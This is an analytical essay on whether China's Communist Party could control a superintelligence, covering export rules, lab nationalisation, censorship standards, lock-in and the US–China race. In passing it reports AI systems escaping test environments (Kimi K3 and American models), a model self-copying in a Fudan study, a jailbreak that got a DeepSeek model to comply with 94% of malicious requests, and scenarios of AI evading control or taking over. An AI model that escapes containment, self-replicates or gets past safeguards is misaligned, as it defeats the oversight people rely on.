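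In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of the models themselves. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses the draft. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

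The Party has also shown that it will punish companies that displease it. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted his payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Officials later punished the ride-hailing company Didi and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and the companies complied.

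Besides obedience, officials may have wanted companies to invest in different technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that China used the crackdown to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars. Alibaba's later conduct fits this argument. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders, and a week later the company announced its 380 billion yuan investment plan. But DeepSeek had just startled the industry with a cheap and capable model, so Alibaba also had a commercial reason to spend.

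However, regulators stopped the listing late, when Ant's payment app already had about a billion users. They could still take their time breaking up its business model because the delay did not make the payments company harder to regulate. A laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion might become harder to regulate while officials deliberate.

### Ministries and provinces

The Chinese agencies responsible for AI want different things from it. The Cyberspace Administration worries most about content, the industry ministry wants AI in factories, and the Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, acting alone, published draft rules on generative AI that required all model output to be true and accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Seven agencies, including those for economic planning, science and industry, issued the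 final version in July. They softened the accuracy requirement, dropped those fines and exempted anyone who developed or used a model without offering it to the public.

The agencies also compete for authority. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The commerce ministry reviewed the sale, but the economic planning agency led the security review that forced Meta to undo it. ChinaTalk notes that under the proposed export rules a similar deal would need an export licence, which would make the commerce ministry's procedures central to the next case.

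City and provincial governments have reasons to protect AI companies. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, which is based in Beijing. Officials whose city has invested in a laboratory might not want inspectors to close it. During the campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in some northern provinces under-reported emissions to protect local industry until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Those inspectors could measure the air outside a steelworks, but to find out what an unreleased model can do, they would need access to the model and people who knew how to test it.

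### What taking over a laboratory would involve

The state could also nationalise a laboratory. One precedent is its takeover of Anbang, a private insurance group, in February 2018. Regulators ran the company for two years, put 60.8 billion yuan into it and moved its sound businesses into a new state-controlled insurer. A court sentenced its chairman to 18 years in prison.

The state could seize an AI model more easily than an insurance company. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes and fits on a portable disk. But the state would also need chips to run the model and the people who could build the next one. DeepSeek's technical reports list about 200 contributors. Officials could stop such researchers from leaving the country and order them to keep working, but few officials could tell whether a researcher was doing their best. A model that nobody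 improved would fall behind within months.

Foreign shareholders would complicate a takeover. Global investors own about 60% of ByteDance, according to the company, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Both have parent companies outside China that control much of the Chinese business through contracts. The state could seize the Chinese operations and leave the shareholders with very little. This would be quick, but it would scare investors away from other Chinese technology companies and would not give Beijing the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

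Whichever ministry or army department ran a nationalised laboratory would gain power over the others, and its leaders would be tempted to hide failures from Xi. The targets that the state sets for its own companies suit steel or electricity production better than research with unpredictable results. Beijing might therefore prefer to keep a laboratory legally private while classifying its most important project, supplying its chips and choosing its leaders.

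### Whether the Party would refuse to build superintelligence

None of these levers would matter much if the Party never allowed anyone to build superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, says China has little incentive to build even AGI because its leaders want to stay in control. Applied to superintelligence, his argument has four premises: the Party puts its own rule first, superintelligence would threaten that rule, the Party knows this, and it can refrain from building superintelligence.

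Official doctrine ranks political security above every other kind, which is good evidence that the Party puts its own rule first. But the Party doesn't avoid every technology that could weaken it. It let its citizens use the internet and built a vast censorship system to manage the consequences. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told CNBC, in an interview reproduced in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, that predictions of the internet threatening Party rule had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do at home. The internet is a limited comparison, though, because a superintelligence might actively try to evade the Party's controls.

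A superintelligence that escaped control could end the Party's rule, whereas an obedient one would strengthen it. The risk to the Party also depends on what the United States does. Tegmark says the Chinese government would have reason not to build superintelligence even if the United States did not exist. He is right about that case, but a rival can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the Party faced a 20% chance of losing power to an escaped Chinese system if China built superintelligence, and a 30% chance of losing power to an American one if China refrained. Building it would then be less risky for the Party.

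| Situation | Risk to Party rule if China refrains | Risk if China builds |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0% | 20% |
| Building removes the American threat | 30% | 20% |
| Building halves the American threat | 30% | 32% |

In the last row, the Party faces a 20% risk from its own system and, in the other 80% of cases, a 15% risk from the American one. With these invented numbers, building lowers the Party's total risk only if it cuts the American threat from 30% to below 12.5%. A leadership that cared only about staying in power could therefore choose either course, depending on how it judged two risks that nobody knows how to measure. If the Americans lost control of their own system, a Chinese one might offer no protection.

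### Musk's warning to Chinese officials

In the best-known account of the Party learning of this danger, Elon Musk warned Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that if someone built superintelligence, it would control China instead of the Communist Party. Tegmark told CNBC in late 2024 that Musk had described the meeting to him. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, some had never thought about the possibility, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

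Elon Musk says he warned China's leaders that a digital superintelligence could unseat their government. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* (2023) reported his account in July, and Dylan Butts of the *South China Morning Post* dated the conversation to Musk's visit that May. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) cites a Reuters report that he met Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and the Party's sixth-ranking official, though neither Musk nor the government announced the meeting. Musk thought his warning had "resonated", because no government wants to be unseated. But TechSpot reports that he also admitted to having "some vested interests in China", which include Tesla's Shanghai factory, and no Chinese official has publicly described the conversation.

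The dates do not support the claim that the warning prompted China's first AI rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| 10 January 2023 | Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content take effect |
| 11 April 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| 1 June 2023 | Musk leaves China |
| 13 July 2023 | Seven agencies publish the final rules on generative AI |

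China already had two sets of binding rules on AI before Musk's visit, and it published draft rules on generative AI seven weeks before he arrived. The final version followed six weeks after he left, so "less than a month" is also wrong. This timetable fits Musk's first comments on the trip, reported in AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023), that Chinese officials had told him about their plans for new regulations.

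Tegmark placed the meeting in early 2023, so he might have meant an earlier conversation, perhaps by video. The rules on algorithms and synthetic content would still have come before it. The changes to the generative AI rules after Musk's visit also don't fit Tegmark's account. They exempted models that companies keep to themselves, which would have been an unlikely choice if the agencies had been acting out of fear of superintelligence.

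### What Chinese officials and scientists say about loss of control

Chinese officials later wrote about loss of control in a document that their own experts drafted. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published in September 2024, says that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The second version, published a year later, adds that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that such systems could end up "vying with humanity for control".

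SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, explains that the framework sorts risks into five levels according to how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. The framework also describes countermeasures. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and operators should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would help if a system malfunctioned, but much less in the scenario the framework itself describes, because switching off one data centre does not stop copies running elsewhere.

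The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect it to shape technical standards, and perhaps regulations, much faster than a similar document would in the United States. Alibaba and Huawei helped write it, and it was released at a domestic cybersecurity event, which suggests that it was meant for Chinese regulators and companies to use. However, the binding rules have so far mainly covered political content, and Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

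Loss of control has since become a more prominent subject. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion followed in November. By the end of 2026, at least some senior officials in Beijing had almost certainly heard of the danger.

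Officials may still disagree about what the danger is. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The Chinese word can mean that a machine breaks its rules, or that people can no longer manage it. A chatbot that insults the Party would count only in the first sense, so an official could report progress on "loss of control" after fixing only the chatbot.

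Some Chinese scientists clearly mean the second kind. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In December of that year, researchers at Fudan University reported that a model from Alibaba had copied itself in 90% of trials. They had told it to do so on a computer they had given it, so it did not have to get past any security. They still concluded that AI had already crossed the red line on self-copying.

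The subject has also reached the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student there, published a paper in 2025 that compared a catastrophic AI accident to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Party readers would recognise the political meaning of the comparison, since Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. A student's paper does not show what the leadership thinks, but someone at the school is unlikely to publish ideas that the Party forbids.

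### Whether the Party could hold back

If the Party decided not to build superintelligence, it would have to stop every Chinese company from building it. Its record with other technologies is mixed. In 2021 Beijing banned Bitcoin mining, which uses large numbers of specialised computers, when nearly half of the world's mining took place in China. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share fell to about zero that summer, then recovered to about a fifth by January 2022 because miners had carried on in secret. A frontier training run needs far more expensive chips in one place, so it would be easier to find than a Bitcoin mine, but it could also have much more powerful protectors.

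Current Chinese rules would not stop a company from starting an intelligence explosion. The most likely starting point would be a model that a company used only to improve its own research, and the generative AI rules exempt such models. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the technologies Beijing wants to ban from export include AI that is good at escaping test environments and copying itself. A company could still build such a system in China. The commerce ministry said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), but for now they would mainly keep dangerous systems under Chinese control.

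Beijing could close these gaps by licensing large training runs and sending inspectors into laboratories. It would then have to decide when to stop development, which would be hard because each new model is only a little better than the last and no company announces that its next one will be a superintelligence. Each model also makes money, so the officials who promised growth from AI would have to argue for halting it. Sheehan and Singer also think that China is behind the United States in testing the most dangerous abilities of advanced models, so its inspectors could miss the point at which they should object.

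The Party might believe that it can have superintelligence and keep control of it. Johnson, who thinks AGI is already a priority for Beijing, expects that if Beijing succeeds, the technology will be bound to "Party-state governance". On that view, the leadership is more likely to demand that companies build an obedient superintelligence than to forbid them from building one.

### Whether a censored model is an obedient one

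Officials who hope for an obedient superintelligence could point to today's chatbots. Under the 2023 rules, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", twelve values the Party adopted in 2012 that include patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. It must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies must test their models on at least 300 questions that a chatbot should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. The models must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

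Chinese companies have largely met these demands, which is good evidence that the Party can control them. It can delay a product until the company complies, and companies have hired people and built tools to meet the requirements. That experience would be useful if Beijing ever wanted to test models for more dangerous abilities.

It is much weaker evidence of control over the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 40,000 questions and answers, and reported that the model then discussed forbidden subjects freely and reasoned as well as before. If so little training can remove a model's political obedience, that obedience is probably not deeply connected to the rest of its behavior.

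Training a model to obey on one subject can also change its behaviour on others. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write software and found serious flaws in 19% of the results. When the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental side effect of political training, but could not prove it. If so, the training that made R1 more acceptable to the censors also made it less reliable for engineers in Tibet.

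Moonshot most clearly illustrates the difference between controlling a company and controlling its AI system. Like every company with a public chatbot in China, it has to satisfy the censors. But in August 2026 its Kimi K3 model escaped a test environment built by the British government's AI Security Institute to contain it, according to The Straits Times. American models have done the same, so Chinese developers are not unusually careless. A model can pass the censors' test and still escape because the test covers what it says to users, not what it does with a computer.

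Tests of any size can miss rare failures. A system that disobeyed once in 10,000 decisions would have a 97% chance of answering 300 test questions without disobeying. If it then made a million decisions a day for the army, it would disobey about 100 times daily.

Even a superintelligence that sincerely followed the core socialist values might disappoint the Party, because those values include democracy and the Party claims the authority to define it. A system trained on much of the world's writing would also know what democracy means elsewhere, so its trainers would have to teach it to always accept the Party's definition, even after the Party changed it.

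Censors can see at once whether a chatbot's answer about the 1989 protests breaks the rules, because they understand the subject better than the model does. They would lose this advantage with a superintelligence. If one redesigned China's missile-warning network, no official could check the work in the same way. Officials would have to ask another AI whether the design was safe, and they would then need to know whether that AI was obedient.

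## Whether Party rule could become permanent

A Party that controlled a superintelligence could try to use it to stay in power for good. Researchers call this outcome lock-in, meaning that a political order is so stable that nothing inside or outside it can change it. *What is lock-in* quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who considers a feature of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A long period in office alone does not meet that standard. The Party has governed China for 77 years, but the Soviet Communist Party fell after 74 years in power, and few people had expected it to.

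Permanent rule is hard to achieve because small risks add up over time. Suppose six things could end Party rule and each has a 0.3% chance of doing so in any year. The Party would then have a 16% chance of lasting another century. If superintelligence removed five of the six, that chance would rise to 74%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only 5%.

### What has ended autocracies so far

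Autocracies have ended through popular revolt, coups, the death of a leader, economic failure, foreign defeat and a loss of belief among the rulers, often in combination.

Superintelligence would probably help the Party most by preventing revolts, because machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider an extreme case of surveillance, in which an AI as capable as a person watches every citizen all the time. They estimate that renting enough computing power for one such AI cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people would cost about $123 trillion a year, more than six times China's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continues, the cost would fall to 1% of China's present output in roughly 11 to 36 years. Watching only likely organisers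 would become affordable much sooner.

Coups are harder to rule out, because anyone who could change the instructions of AI guards could turn them against the leader.

A leader's death matters less to a regime's survival than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. After Mao died, the Party stayed in power but soon abandoned most of his economic policies, which is consistent with both claims. Superintelligent advisers trained on a leader's views could stay in use after he dies, which might preserve his policies as well as his party's rule.

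An economic crisis helped bring down Indonesia's President Suharto in 1998, after 32 years in power. Superintelligence could make such crises rarer by speeding up growth, and less dangerous to a government funded by the profits of AI companies.

China's nuclear weapons protect the Party from foreign defeat, since no country has invaded a nuclear-armed state and overthrown its government. Superintelligence could weaken this protection if the United States developed it first and could use it to disarm China.

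Of the things that could end Party rule, loss of belief within the Party is the hardest to prevent. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang, a party once organised on Soviet lines, lifted martial law in 1987 and held a free presidential election in 1996. Personalised AI propaganda might keep the Chinese public loyal, but it would not stop a general secretary from deciding, as Taiwan's leaders did, that the system should change. To prevent that, an AI system would have to enforce the Party's original goals against the Party's leader.

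### How AI could hold a state to its original goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a system would be feasible once AI could do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, so it would not require superintelligence. They say they are describing what could be built, not what people are likely to build.

An AI system meant to keep the Party in power permanently would first need an exact record of its goals. A written constitution is short, and later rulers can reinterpret it. An AI could store a much fuller understanding of what its founders wanted, and keep the data intact with error correction and copies in many places. Suppose engineers in 2035 trained a system to preserve the Party's leading role, and in 2090 a general secretary proposed contested elections. The system could start a copy of the 2035 version, explain the proposal to it and ask whether the proposal was acceptable.

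The AI systems pursuing those goals would also have to stay loyal as they learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a tested state, having other AI systems supervise them, and letting several copies vote on important decisions. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases.

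Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber people and disloyal machines, and use them to stop anyone from building a rival power. They think such an institution could last for millions of years. They are confident that it could store its goals and defend itself, but less sure that AI could be made loyal and kept loyal.

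### What could still undo it

AI could transform the world without making anything permanent. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in* (2021) describes one such future, in which billions of years of unpredictable events follow the arrival of advanced AI.

The system's goals could drift. Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes, and five copies of one model might share a flaw. The 2035 copy's answer would also depend on who described the proposal. Finnveden and colleagues would brief several copies differently and compare their answers. If comparing answers failed, the institution could refuse to consider unsettling ideas, or even halt technological progress. This would be dangerous for a state with rivals. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

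The leaders would also have to agree on what to preserve, but Xi and his colleagues would want systems with different loyalties. AI might let people who distrusted each other build a system to enforce a compromise, but each of them would have to give up the chance to renegotiate later. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never change. They also point out that leaders could increase stability gradually, so there might be no single decision for opponents to block.

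Foreign competition would prevent China from gaining the dominance that the argument assumes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* predicts that competitors will copy any breakthrough. This is a strong objection to the claim that a Chinese regime could control the world forever, but a weaker one to the claim that the Party could rule China permanently, because that would require only a stalemate abroad.

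If the AI stopped obeying, the Party could lose power without anyone else in China gaining it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a failure to control advanced AI would probably end with AI systems ruling the world. They think lock-in requires only a relatively easy form of control, because a dominant state could use slow, well-understood systems and ban the rest. China could not limit itself to such systems while it was competing with American companies.

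### Amodei's argument about autocracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that AI could entrench autocracies. He says today's dictators are limited by what the people who carry out their orders are willing to do, and that AI would remove this limit. The AI tools that worry him most are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He thinks China has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", and that this may be the default outcome there.

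Amodei's argument is strongest on revolts, because studies of Chinese police already show that AI has some effect. It is weaker on whether repression would become permanent, since rulers can still fall out, die or change their minds. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accordingly calls AI-enabled repression "potentially permanent". Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the chip restrictions that Amodei uses this argument to support.

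Amodei also wrote in January that one could go further and conclude that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. In an interview published on 13 February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said this sounded like a claim that the Communist Party could not exist after AGI. Amodei replied that he had been exploring that view without necessarily endorsing it. He said a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to take destabilising action now. He believes, however, that autocracy will become a more serious problem and that democracies should have more bargaining power when countries negotiate rules for AI.

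Amodei hopes that dictatorships will become "morally obsolete", much as feudalism became unworkable after industrialisation. Patel asked why democracy might not become obsolete instead, and Amodei agreed that either outcome was possible. The comparison with feudalism may even weaken his case, because industrialisation gave workers bargaining power that AI might take away.

Amodei also hopes that everyone in an authoritarian country could have a personal AI that protected them from surveillance, and that the government could not ban it without losing power. He admits that people once expected the internet and social media to weaken dictators, and that this didn't happen. Chinese citizens would also find it harder to run such AI if American companies sold no chips to China.

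Patel doubts that a government needs very good AI to stay in power. He imagines a North Korea whose AI is much worse than everyone else's but still good enough to control its people. If he is right, an American lead in AI would not prevent the Party's rule from becoming permanent.

### Whether wealth would liberalise China

A superintelligence that made China much richer might not make it democratic. In a 1997 study, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that wealth helps existing democracies survive but does little to turn dictatorships into democracies. China's income per person has risen more than tenfold since 2000, yet in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms. However, South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s after decades of fast growth, and new wealth from superintelligence could revive the hope, held by many Western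 politicians around 2000, that trade and rising incomes would liberalise China.

Wealth from AI would probably be even less likely to bring political change than China's growth over the past 40 years, because people could become richer without the state needing their work. Patel still thinks engaging with China was right, because more than a billion people became much better off even though the political system stayed authoritarian.

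### Three feared outcomes

People who warn about a Chinese superintelligence may mean that Party rule will become permanent inside China, that China will dominate other countries, or that other governments will copy China's political model. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, complains that American politicians and AI executives conflate fears like these.

| Feared outcome | Evidence for it | What that evidence leaves open |
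|---|---|---|
| Party rule becomes permanent in China | Surveillance in Xinjiang; the high rank of political security | Whether China would attack or control anyone else |
| China dominates other countries | Its military build-up; its claim to Taiwan | Whether Party rule at home would last |
| Other governments adopt China's model | Exports of surveillance technology | Whether those governments would obey Beijing |

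Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes three claims together. It says that the Party surveils ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent, and that the army is already using Chinese models. Each may be true, but Xinjiang shows only what the Party does to people it already governs. A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras may have been repressive before it bought them, and it need not take orders from Beijing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a similar criticism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI.

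Panickssery considers the fear of conquest unfounded. He points out that China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and that China spends 1.7% of its output on its armed forces, compared with 3.4% in the United States. But he overstates his case by saying that China has never attacked a country it does not border or tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly. A Ming dynasty fleet captured a king in Sri Lanka around 1411, and Mao's government backed communist guerrillas in Burma and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

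The record is also a poor guide to what a much stronger China would do. Panickssery admits that a European who dismissed the United States in 1895 because of its tiny army would soon have been proved wrong. One of his readers thinks any Chinese government with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world, since this would take little effort and almost certainly work. That argument depends on the monopoly rather than on anything China has done, and it would apply to most governments.

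Party rule could become permanent inside China without either of the other outcomes. Amodei compares one possible future to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which rival powers cannot defeat each other but repress their own people.

### Whether a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks why AGI loyal to Washington should be better than AGI loyal to Beijing. Some readers replied that China's secrecy would make accidents harder to notice, and that American courts, newspapers and voters can restrain a government. Another reader thought China would share the wealth more fairly, but others pointed to Xi's dislike of welfare payments and his treatment of the Uyghurs.

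One reader thought the first question was which country's companies were more likely to build a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results favour the American companies, but they mainly concern misuse by customers, and American models have also escaped their test environments.

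How bad Party rule would be also depends on who is affected. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) regards authoritarianism as mostly a domestic question. It matters enormously to a Uyghur in Xinjiang, but a Brazilian might care more about which government was likelier to interfere in Brazil, where Washington has the worse record. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* takes a fairly utilitarian view, on which some common objections to the Party matter less in the long run than they seem to. It concedes that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

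The strongest argument for preferring the American system is that its mistakes are easier to reverse. A LessWrong commenter notes that Americans can change course every four years, while the Chinese may not get that chance before the future is fixed. This advantage depends on the United States continuing to hold elections.

### Entrenchment in a democracy

An elected leader could use the same AI to avoid leaving office. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying group and democracies with advanced AI as the second. He says that because AI tools take so few people to operate, a government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens.

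China's leaders would need fewer steps to make their rule permanent, because they would not have to cancel elections or defy independent courts. An American president would have to do both and also overcome state governments, which run elections and command their own police. But a drone force that obeyed only the president would weaken all of these checks, so Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used abroad. In China, the Party supervises judges, so a judge with such a switch could restrain the army only as far as the Party allowed.

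AI could also stop an elected government from interfering with the next election. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals that a stable institution could preserve. A country might therefore train its military AI systems to accept orders only from a government that had held its elections on time. Its citizens would have to decide who could change that rule, since a rule that nobody could change would itself be a form of lock-in.

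## The case for racing and for restricting China's access to chips

Americans who think a Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one often conclude that the United States should build superintelligence first and that China should have as few advanced chips as possible. The United States could adopt either policy without the other. It could race while selling China chips, as it roughly did for much of 2026, or withhold chips while slowing its own companies.

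### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it more carefully than most of its supporters do. They define a country as racing to AGI when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that slow its own companies and try to slow its rivals.

They find four assumptions behind this policy:

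- AGI, or some other very powerful AI, is feasible soon.
- A country that controls it while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other country's security and prosperity will then depend on who that country is.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

The evidence that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over China is weak, because China could probably still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The evidence that China is racing is also weak, because its plans mostly concern applications and domestic chips.

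These assumptions concern only national self-interest. Someone who thinks the United States has a moral duty to race must also show that an American victory would be better for the world.

Many supporters of racing accept that AGI might escape human control, but still think speed is worth the risk. AI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and raise incomes, and any delay would postpone these benefits. Safety research may also depend on more capable AI, since researchers need powerful models to study and could use them as assistants. And if AI starts to speed up AI research, a short delay could leave a country far behind.

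On this view, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly even though both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs for one country, where only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The country gains by racing whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, when each could have had 3 if neither had raced.

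### Who argues for racing

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case. His position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not "screw it up". He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and wants it to protect the laboratories from spies and keep the largest computing clusters in the United States.

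Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly for safety. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could spend several months during the most dangerous part of an intelligence explosion checking whether its systems were obedient. He would also use the lead to bargain, offering China a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits.

This plan needs a president willing to give up part of a lead he considers vital. If the American lead is about four months, as Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models suggests, a six-month pause would use it all up. The president would also have to trust an estimate of the lead that nobody can make with confidence. He would find it harder to pause the more he believed Aschenbrenner's warnings about China.

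In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent than the commission intended. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and spies inside it helped the Soviet Union build its own.

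The White House has since adopted the language of racing. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called an American victory "imperative". In late September 2026 Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But he had also been allowing Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell powerful chips to China, which fits poorly with a policy of slowing a rival.

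Company executives often present the race as a defence of democracy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk".

### Objections to racing

The prisoner's dilemma above leaves out the danger that racing itself creates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several independent routes to catastrophe, including AI that escapes control, a winner who abuses its power, and preventive war, so someone who doubts that AI will escape control still has to worry about the others. A race would make these catastrophes more likely because it leaves less time for testing and for society to adapt.

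Suppose that every country that races creates a danger worth 1.5 to both countries. The payoffs then become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Country races | 2.5 | −1 |

Racing is now better only if the rival races too, so with these invented numbers a country should race only if it thinks the chance of that is above 50%. Racing would always be best if the danger were set below 1, and never best if it were set above 2. The choice therefore depends on how dangerous a race would be and on what China intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

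Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people and organisations associated with the United States created the story of a race to AGI. Chinese government documents contain little about AGI, which gives his argument some support. If he is right, American policymakers may be reacting to their own side's predictions, and Chinese officials who hear those predictions may decide they have to race.

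Some of the people who say the United States is in a race with China also profit from that story. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that rules on copyrighted material would harm America's prospects. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban, but the ban did not become law.

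Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He thinks this belief persists because companies dislike oversight and politicians like simple stories. He also argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify the sacrifice. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that without safety rules, both countries become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI they cannot control.

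The shrinking gap is good evidence that leads are normally short, but a racer who expects an intelligence explosion could reply that this pattern would not hold during one. Abiri's claim that good regulation can speed up innovation has weaker support. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which gave carmakers a reason to develop cleaner cars that they could sell. A company that delays a model for months of safety tests may gain nothing it can sell.

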